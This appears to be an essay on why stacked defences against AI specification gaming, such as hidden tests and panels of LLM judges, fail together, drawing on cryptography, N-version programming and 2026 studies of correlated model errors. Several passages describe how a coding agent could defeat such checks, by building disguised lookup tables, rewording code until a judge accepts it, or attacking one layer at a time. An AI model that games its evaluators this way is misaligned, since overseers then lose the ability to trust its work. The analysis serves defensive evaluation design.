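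Requiring success on every puzzle also makes it harder for honest solvers to pass. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (2007) therefore proposes setting many challenges and accepting a solver that passes a larger share than an attacker could expect to. Suppose an honest solver passes 90 percent of independent challenges and an attacker 10 percent. If a solver must pass all 20 challenges, the honest solver succeeds only 12 percent of the time. If it must pass at least 12 of the 20, the honest solver almost always succeeds, and the attacker's chance is below one in ten million. This rule suits a set of similar tests, but it's risky for a stack of different defences, since an exploit could fail the only check that detects it and still pass overall.

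### Independent copies that add nothing

The costs of independent puzzles may not multiply if the attacker can use one puzzle to answer another. In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor (1997) studied protocols where one party tries to convince another that a claim is true, and only limited computing power prevents cheating. For protocols with three rounds of messages, running many copies side by side makes cheating exponentially harder. But they constructed four-round protocols where extra copies don't reduce the chance of successful cheating at all.

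Canetti and colleagues adapted this construction into a puzzle with sealed envelopes, which stand for a cryptographic device called a commitment. Each envelope contains a 0 or a 1. The solver receives one envelope and has to return two different ones, so that the three together contain an even number of 1s. It can't see inside its envelope, so it succeeds about half the time. Three independent puzzles are no harder than one, because the solver can answer each puzzle with the envelopes from the other two. If the three envelopes contain an even number of 1s, which happens half the time, all three answers are correct. Solving the puzzles separately would succeed only about one time in eight.

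This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these puzzles aren't even weakly verifiable. Checking an answer means opening the solver's cryptographic commitments, which even the puzzle's author can't do quickly. The example also assumes a kind of commitment that cryptographers had not yet proved possible without a shared random string, although Canetti and colleagues thought the assumption reasonable.

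Pietrzak and Wikström (2010), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, later constructed a single eight-round protocol for which no feasible number of copies lowers the chance of successful cheating below a fixed level. But Haitner, in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, showed that a slight change to any protocol of this type makes repetition effective.

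A coding agent could exploit a stack in a similar way if one layer uses another's result as evidence. Suppose the judge can read the test results and treats a full set of passes as a sign of good code. An agent that has cheated on the tests can then use the results to get past the judge, even if the developer built the two layers separately.

### Breaking layers one at a time

Double encryption is the best-known case in which people hoped a second layer would multiply an attacker's work, but it didn't. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, so an attacker who tries every key has to test 2⁵⁶ of them, or about 72 quadrillion. Encrypting a message twice with different keys gives 2¹¹² possible pairs of keys. If the attacker had to test every pair, the work would multiply.

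*Double DES*, a set of university notes from NKU, explains how an attacker can avoid this with a meet-in-the-middle attack. Given a message and its encrypted version, the attacker encrypts the message with every possible first key and stores the results, then decrypts the encrypted version with every possible second key and looks for a match. Checking the matches against a second known message rules out pairs of keys that matched by accident. The attack takes about 2⁵⁷ steps, only twice as many as breaking a single key.

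When a message is encrypted twice with different keys, the search times for the two keys add instead of multiplying, because the attacker can work out the value between the two encryptions from either end and so search for each key separately. This can happen even if the keys are independent and the cipher is flawless, as Dinur, Dunkelman and colleagues note in *Multiple Results on Multiple Encryption*. The attack needs an enormous amount of memory to store 2⁵⁶ results. Dinur and colleagues point out that time multiplied by memory still equals the square of the number of single keys, which is the product the two layers were meant to give, but an attacker with plenty of memory can avoid most of the extra time.

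Adding a third encryption step doesn't necessarily help. *On the security of multiple encryption* (1981) examined a scheme that encrypts with one key, decrypts with another and then encrypts with the first again. An attacker who can choose some of the messages can break it in about 2⁵⁶ operations, with a similar amount of memory, so it's hardly stronger than double encryption. With three separate keys, however, NKU puts the effective strength at 112 bits. The second key adds about one bit of strength and the third adds 55, so the value of a layer can depend heavily on the other layers.

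An agent gaming a specification can attack in the same way if it can test its exploit against one layer at a time. An agent with a copy of the hidden tests can build a lookup table that passes them, and one with access to the judge's model can separately practise disguising the exploit. The developer can't prevent this by giving only overall feedback, because the agent never has to submit its intermediate attempts.

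Joux (2004), in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, found another way to break layers in turn. A hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short fingerprint, and an attacker often wants a collision, two messages with the same fingerprint. Finding a collision for a 160-bit fingerprint takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Many cryptographers believed that joining the fingerprints from two independent hash functions would multiply the attempts needed for each, giving roughly 2¹⁶⁰.

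Joux's attack works if one of the two functions is iterated, meaning it processes a message block by block. The attacker finds two different blocks for the first position that leave the function in the same state, then does the same for each following position. After 80 such searches, the attacker can choose between two blocks at each of 80 positions, which gives 2⁸⁰ different messages with the same first fingerprint. Two of those messages will probably also have the same second fingerprint. The whole attack takes about 2⁸⁶ or 2⁸⁷ steps, even if the other function is perfectly random and unrelated to the first.

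The attack succeeds because the attacker can easily produce an enormous number of variations that the first function can't tell apart. An agent can do something similar in coding tasks. Tests that only run a function don't check its comments or variable names, so an agent whose table passes the tests can keep rewording them until the judge accepts the code. A judge that reads those comments and names therefore adds to the cost without multiplying it, even though it uses different evidence from the tests.

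Joux's result depends on the iterated design, and when he examined several published schemes that seemed at risk, all happened to be immune. *Design Principles for Iterated Hash Functions* (Lucks, 2004) showed that a larger internal state makes iterated functions more resistant to such attacks. In this case, improving the first layer was more useful than adding another.

### When the average cost adds but early success is rare

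The average number of attempts can understate how much protection a stack of defences gives. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, modelled an attack on a motor that receives encrypted messages over three channels. The system acts on the majority of the channels, so an attacker needs the keys to two of them. There are normally too many possible keys to search, but they assume that a flaw makes a search feasible. The attacker tries keys at random and can tell when one is correct because the decrypted message contains a valid checksum.

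The best strategy is to concentrate on one channel until its key turns up, because each wrong key makes the remaining candidates for that channel more likely. Let τ be the attacker's effort as a fraction of a complete search for one key. If all the channels share a key, the chance of success is τ. If the keys are different, it is about

τ² / 2.

If an attacker has enough effort for a fraction τ of a complete search for one key, the chance of finding two keys in turn is τ² / 2. The chances multiply because the attacker has to find both keys, and the product is halved because only the effort left over from the first search is available for the second. With a tenth of a complete search, the attacker's chance falls from 10 percent for one key to 0.5 percent for two. For three keys the chance is τ³ / 6, or one in 6,000.

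Two keys still take only twice as much effort as one, both on average and to guarantee success. The increase is larger for attackers who accept less than certainty. A 20 percent chance of success takes more than three times as much effort with two keys as with one, and a 2 percent chance takes almost ten times as much.

The coding example behaves similarly. With layer-by-layer feedback and separable parts, an agent that works on one layer at a time needs an average of only 30 attempts to beat three layers, compared with 10 for one. But an agent limited to five attempts would beat a single layer 41 percent of the time and all three less than 1 percent. Such a stack could therefore be useful against an agent with few attempts, but much less useful against a long training run.

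Gashi and colleagues also found that different keys add little protection when each is easy to find. If the attacker wants a chance of success between 50 and 100 percent, finding two keys takes only 1.7 to 2 times as much effort as finding one. Their model assumes that finding one key doesn't help with the next, and they warn that unjustified assumptions of independence have undermined many earlier analyses.

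They also considered hidden flaws in the encryption products. Suppose five versions are on the market and attackers secretly know how to break one of them. If the designer uses one version in all three channels, attackers have a 20 percent chance of being able to both read the messages and take control. With three different versions, they can never control a majority, but their chance of being able to read at least one channel rises to 60 percent. A developer who keeps the same test answers in separate systems takes a similar risk, because the agent needs to break into only one of them.

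## Why do separately built defences fail on the same cases?

Engineers who write safety-critical software have faced this problem for decades. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, a computer runs every version on each input, and a voter picks the majority answer. The vote corrects a mistake only if most versions don't share it. In a layered defence, an exploit has to get past every layer, not just a majority, but both methods help less when separately built parts often fail on the same cases.

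### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Early analyses of N-version programming assumed that programs written separately would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the specification of a small anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 finished versions had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that a shared set wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

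Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests.

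To see how many shared failures chance alone would produce, they started from each version's own failure rate, pᵢ. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails a given test is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If versions fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same test is one minus the probability that none fails and the probability that exactly one fails. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 such tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

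The gap widens for larger groups, which matters for a stack of three or more layers. If the versions failed independently at the same rates, we would expect three or more to fail together on less than one of the million tests. This happened on 704 tests, including two on which eight versions failed.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved versions from both universities. The programmers had misunderstood the same things. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and a natural method is to measure the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This fault made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and all 37 were among the 231. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts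 of the problem were hardest, the answers were strikingly similar. Experience didn't help much either, as the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

Debugging may also make the remaining failures more alike. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch mistakes that only one programmer makes, while common misconceptions survive. The same could happen to defences against specification gaming. If a developer improves every layer against the same list of known exploits, the remaining exploits may be ones that nobody considered when building any of the layers.

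The experiment used a single small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming strongly criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined one hypothesis, that the versions' failures were statistically independent. They had concluded that calculations based on independence could overestimate the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions were useless.

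### Hard cases make failures coincide

A simple model explains this pattern without assuming any contact between the programmers. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defines θ(x) as the proportion of all the people who might write a program whose version would fail on input x. For a defence, θ(x) is the chance that a layer built by a randomly chosen person lets exploit x through.

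Suppose a developer picks two builders at random from this population and keeps them apart. On any particular case x, their layers fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the cases gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both layers would fail if they were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. A variance can't be negative, so on average separately built layers fail together at least as often as independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee prove that they fail together exactly as often as predicted only if θ is the same for every case that can arise, meaning that no case is harder than another.

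For example, suppose θ is 0.5 on 10 percent of cases and 0 on the rest. Each layer then fails on 5 percent of all cases.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, in fact | All fail on a hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.625% | 6.25% |

If the layers were independent, each new one would cut joint failures by a factor of 20. Here each new layer only halves them, because only hard cases get past the first layer, and every other layer has an even chance of failing on those. The misconfigured machines in the earlier example are the extreme version of this, where θ is 1 on some cases and 0 on the rest.

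These figures are averages over all the layers the population might build. Three particular layers may do better or worse, so the model can't replace a measurement of the actual stack. But it explains why a developer shouldn't multiply the layers' failure rates just because different people built them.

### An attacker that chooses its cases

So far the cases have arrived at random, as they did in Knight and Leveson's tests, but an attacker has no reason to try them in the same proportions. In the example above, a developer who multiplied the three failure rates would expect one attempt in 8,000 to get past all three layers. Random attempts succeed once in 80 tries on average, and an attacker that submits only hard cases succeeds once in 8. Similarly, an attacker in the date-conversion example could need fewer than the 1,000 attempts calculated for three independent layers if some disguises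 are much harder to detect than others.

Because training reinforces only the exploits that succeed, the model's attempts move towards the hard tenth of cases, even without advance information about which cases those are. The failure rate the developer measured before training therefore becomes steadily less relevant.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probabilities make sense even against an attacker who acts deliberately, which some security engineers doubt. Littlewood and Strigini reason that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, while the defender is still uncertain about when the next one will happen. The attacker is uncertain too, because it doesn't know everything about the system. They compare the objection with an older one about software. A faulty program fails every time it receives the same input, but nobody knows when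 that input will next arrive. For one-off events, they treat a probability as a strength of belief, not as a frequency measured by repetition.

This defence of probability seems right, but the probabilities are still hard to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini think past data can be a fair guide to vandalism by large crowds but almost no guide to a single attack by a hostile government. They suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion, because the pattern of intrusions changes once someone discovers a hole, which intruders may then use intensively.

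### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the layers come from the same population of builders working in much the same way. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that people build by deliberately different methods, as Strigini (2007) explains in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

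P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same cases. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so two layers can fail together less often than they would if they were independent. Suppose method A has a 50 percent chance of failing on one tenth of cases, method B has the same chance on a different tenth, and neither fails anywhere else. Each layer fails 5 percent of the time, but they never fail together, so B stops every attack that targets A's hard cases.

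A developer can also use the model to compare a mixed pair, with one layer built by each method, to matched pairs built by a single method. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the mixed pair's average rate of joint failure is no higher than the mean of the rates for an AA pair and a BB pair. If the two matched pairs are equally good, mixing the methods can't make the expected result worse. But if B is much weaker than A, two layers built by method A may still be the better choice. Strigini notes that developers who pursue difference for its own sake may use inferior or unfamiliar techniques.

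The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate the functions θ_A and θ_B with confidence. Engineers often know what kinds of mistakes a method tends to produce, but they need to know which inputs those mistakes will affect. Strigini finds neither a mathematical basis nor enough evidence for assuming that more varied faults lead to more varied failures. Adding a second source of difference may also help little. For example, if two teams already use different algorithms, giving them different design methods too may not make their failures more varied.

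Even a helpful correction can make the layers more alike. If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification, the manager normally sends the clarification to every team. That removes some errors, but it can also spread the first team's view of the problem, including whatever that team has overlooked.

Shared testing has a similar effect in Strigini's account. Testing two versions on the same set of cases usually improves the pair, but testing each on its own set, chosen separately by the same criterion, is at least as good on average because the versions have fewer chances to keep the same fault.

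Littlewood and Strigini recommend going further and choosing each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Their example is network intrusion detection, but the same reasoning works for monitors that look for gaming. The defender sorts attacks into types and estimates how often each of two monitors misses each type. If the misses are independent within each type, the defender can calculate the chance that both monitors miss an attack by multiplying their miss rates for each type, then averaging the products, weighted by how common each type is.

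Suppose 90 percent of attempted exploits are edits to the tests and 10 percent are disguised lookup tables. Monitor A misses 10 percent of the edits and 90 percent of the lookup tables. A developer can pair it with monitor B, which has the same miss rates, or with monitor C, which misses 90 percent of the edits and 10 percent of the lookup tables.

| Both monitors miss | Original mix | Only edits | Only lookup tables |
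|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9% | 1% | 81% |
| A and C | 9% | 9% | 9% |

On the original mix, the two pairs look equally good. But if the attacker switches to lookup tables, A and B together miss 81 percent of them, while A and C together still miss only 9 percent. Monitor C would look much worse than B in an ordinary comparison, because on its own it misses 82 percent of the original mix, against 18 percent for B. Littlewood and Strigini want evaluators of detection systems to report results by type of attack, since attackers control how common each type is. The method can't help with a type the defender has never seen, and the assumption of independence within a type may fail if some lookup tables are much better disguised than others.

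### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and two studies from 2026 examined whether those versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI agents instead of students. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the 200 entrance tests.

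Twenty-seven of the 48 versions then passed all of a million tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The other 21 versions form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the versions came from different agent systems.

Most of these failures had the same cause. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes enclose them. Changing the agent or the language didn't prevent the mistake. The students in the original experiment also made geometry mistakes. The agents may have made the same mistake partly because they shared training data, but the experiment can't separate this from the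 difficulty of the task.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56 to 68 percent. Much of the fall in the average comes from one very poor version, which failed 10,469 times and which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures each. Voting therefore protected well against one bad version but much less against the mistake that many versions shared.

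In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, as a developer would, and compared the failures of the rest.

On ordinary inputs, 66 percent of the pairs compared failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, 72 percent did. The average measure of overlap rose from 2.04 to 3.39. These results fit the idea that failures coincide on hard cases, but the overlap measure also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The larger number of tests may explain some of the increase in overlap,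 perhaps most of it.

On average, a single program solved 88 percent of the problems, and a vote among five programs solved 91 percent. That gain is 44 percent of the improvement voting would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Using different programming languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly helped.

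| Five programs with the same … | Share of the possible gain | With a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

The choice of models mattered more than the number of programs. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and five-way votes among them achieved 69 percent of the possible gain. For one pair of weaker models, voting among five programs was worse than using one. This is possible under Eckhardt and Lee's model, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on an input where most programs fail. A defence that requires every layer to accept avoids this problem, because an extra layer can't let through an exploit that the others have stopped, although it may reject more honest work.

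Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. In one problem, which asked how values on a grid were connected, the 34 faulty programs they examined failed in 16 different patterns. Most went wrong because they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. Two layers of defence may likewise share a fault even if they fail on different test cases. A developer comparing those failures might miss it, but an attacker that understood it could find a case that defeats both layers.

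No combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS solved 98 percent of the problems its programs were entered for, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97 percent. The study left out the largest models, used contest problems that are much tidier than most real programming tasks, and measured accidental errors rather than attempts at gaming. Its results still give reason for caution when a developer asks one model to write several sets of hidden tests, or to act as several AI judges, whose errors are also correlated.

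### Alignment techniques that share weaknesses

Whole training methods may fail together too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Their concern is catastrophic harm from very capable systems, which is broader than specification gaming, but several of the techniques train a model against an evaluator that it might game. They considered seven conditions in which a technique could fail:

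- Cost: developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept weaker performance.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' aims.
- Collusion: several AI systems work together against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to misbehave in many other areas.
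- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table sets out their verdicts.

| Technique | How it works | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A reward model learns from people's judgements | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system judges answers by written principles | All except cost |
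| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers change how a model represents concepts internally | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
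| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then train stronger ones on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques are easy to add to current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, and two of the three also share a sixth, collusion. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the procedure all three share, in which developers first train a model on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour with feedback. All three also depend on judging work being easier than doing it. If that assumption fails, all three may miss the same well-disguised exploit.

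The table doesn't show how often the techniques would fail together, because the two researchers measured no failure rates. It records their judgement, which they describe as exploratory and uncertain. Two techniques that share a weakness may also differ greatly in how likely it is to make them fail.

The table's entry for iterated amplification doesn't match the paper's discussion. The table lists iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both when AI systems work on different parts of a task. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four of the seven weaknesses instead of two, and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest. A smaller mismatch is that the table marks capability as unclear for Scientist AI, while the text calls it a weakness. Correcting these entries would not change the overlap among the three cheap techniques.

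Dung and Mai's most promising affordable combination is debate with representation engineering. In their table, these defences share only one definite weakness, dangerous generalisation from training. But nobody had yet shown that debate could be built into the training of a leading general-purpose model, so developers may not be able to get the combination's apparent advantage.

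## How many independent judgements does a panel of AI judges give?

A panel of AI judges is one of the easiest layered defences to build, because a developer can add a layer by sending the same output to another language model. But if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, each new verdict adds little information. The effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

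To calculate it, suppose that each of k judges is wrong at the same rate p, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. At a correlation of 0, one judge's mistake reveals nothing about whether another is mistaken. At 1, they are always wrong together. The share of judges who are wrong varies from one output to the next, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives its variance as

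p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

For n independent judges, the variance would be p(1 − p) / n. The two are equal when n is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which is the effective number of judges. If some pairs are more correlated than others, φ is the average over all pairs.

The denominator equals kφ + (1 − φ), which is never less than kφ. So when φ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/φ, however many judges the developer adds. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges are equivalent to slightly less than two independent judges.

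### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead chooses the likelier of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

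On MNLI, the judges were wrong on 32 percent of items on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Two judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 11 percent of items if their errors were independent, but on about 19 percent at this correlation. The full panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, with a 95 percent interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6.

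All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those, so a developer who treated unanimity as near-proof would be badly misled.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. This task is closer to what judges do in a defence against specification gaming.

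| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority accuracy, if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other three tests, but a developer needs a set of correct answers to identify that judge. By contrast, the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, was more accurate than any of its members, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent judges.

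Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the labels made almost no difference to Kohli's result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. More judges didn't help either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on tasks from the same three sources and got effective numbers between 1.97 and 2.23.

However, the count depends on what is measured. Li and colleagues also compared the spread of the panel's answers with the spread among people, and by that measure the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels, depending on the task. They got a higher figure, between 4.2 and 6.5, when they measured how many different ways the judges' errors varied.

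### Disputed answers and the comparison with people

Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three inference datasets, about twice the figure for the panel of models. Kohli simulated the panels of people by drawing ten labels at random from the responses to each item. The comparison favours people because the answer most of them chose is treated as correct. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, a model that interprets it correctly is marked wrong. The real difference may therefore be smaller.

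Many of the shared mistakes are debatable because people also disagreed about the right label. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But disagreement among people can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people chose the same label, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

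The predicted accuracies in the table already partly adjust for hard items, since Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them. On MNLI, this explained only 7 percent of the gap between the predicted and actual accuracy. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to which items are hard for language models, so the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described for programs could still explain much more of the gap.

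Language inference is also a narrow test of a judge, because the sentences are short and the judge chooses from two or three fixed labels. Kohli warns that correlations could differ when judges review code or long answers, as they often must when looking for specification gaming.

### More accurate judges share more mistakes

Many language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the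 time, compared with an expected 13 percent.

More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74 percent. Having the same developer added 2 percentage points to this agreement rate on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared architecture added another 8.

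The questions may explain part of the effect of accuracy. Accurate models make fewer mistakes, and those may be concentrated on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth.

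They also found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own, and that this is worse when both models come from the same developer. In the date-conversion example, the judge and the agent run on the same underlying model, so the judge may approve the agent's unintentional mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges. The table compares three of their panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The open-weight panel has five small, freely available models, each used with two prompts.

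| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They have the lowest effective number of any panel in the table, but the highest accuracy. A developer who chose judges only by effective number would pick the mixed panel, whose majority vote is slightly less accurate. The ten open-weight judges have almost as high an effective number as the mixed panel, but their majority vote is right only 60 percent of the time. Adding weaker judges can still help. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed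 panel had both a higher effective number and a more accurate majority vote than the three leading models.

Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the open-weight judges found each pair of answers, but on RewardBench this left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged. They could not identify what caused the correlation.

Ignoring these shared errors also makes weak evidence look strong. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers from one category of RewardBench and tested whether the ten open-weight judges preferred the better answers. The result was statistically significant in 79 percent of the draws when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52 percent when they counted each pair as a single observation.

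Using judges from several developers reduces the overlap only modestly. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking one model repeatedly is usually worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models, so even an unlimited number of them would give barely more information than one.

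Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared mistakes than the developer's name. They compared the wording of 38 models' answers using a file-compression program, which saves more space on a pair of texts that share patterns. Models with fewer patterns in common also shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22, and they haven't yet tested whether the measure helps in choosing a panel.

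### Why pairwise correlation doesn't fix the joint failure rate

A stack's joint failure rate is how often all its layers fail on the same attempt. With three or more layers, a developer can't calculate this rate from the layers' error rates and pairwise correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with two examples, which we can describe as stacks facing four equally common types of exploit.

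| Type of exploit | Layers that fail in the first stack | Layers that fail in the second stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both stacks, each layer fails on two of the four types, or half of all attempts. Any two layers fail together on one type, or a quarter of attempts, as two independent layers would. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero, and the formula gives an effective number of three for each stack. But the first stack lets no exploits through and the second lets through a quarter, whereas three fully independent layers would let through an eighth.

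The first stack is better only if every layer has to accept. If a majority is enough, the first stack lets through three quarters of the exploits, while the second still lets through one quarter.

Treating the effective number as a count of independent layers and multiplying their failure rates is also a mistake, because it can underestimate how often all the judges fail together. In a large panel where all the judges fail on the same 5 percent of cases, and each fails independently on 20 percent of the rest, each judge is wrong 24 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors is one sixth, so the effective number can't exceed six. Six independent judges with that error rate would all fail on about one case in 5,000, but the judges on this panel all fail on at least one in 20. The calculation can also overestimate joint failure. For Kohli's panel on MNLI, it gives a rate of about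 9 percent, when the actual rate was 5.1 percent.

Chen measured joint failure among 67 models from 21 providers, using 330 mathematics problems that all of them had attempted. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen also fitted a statistical model to the correlations between every pair of AI models. It gives the AI models correlated hidden scores on each problem, drawn from a joint normal distribution, and counts a low score as a failure. It predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.3 percent of problems. The gap is consistent with there being a small group of problems that no model gets right, which pairwise correlations largely miss.

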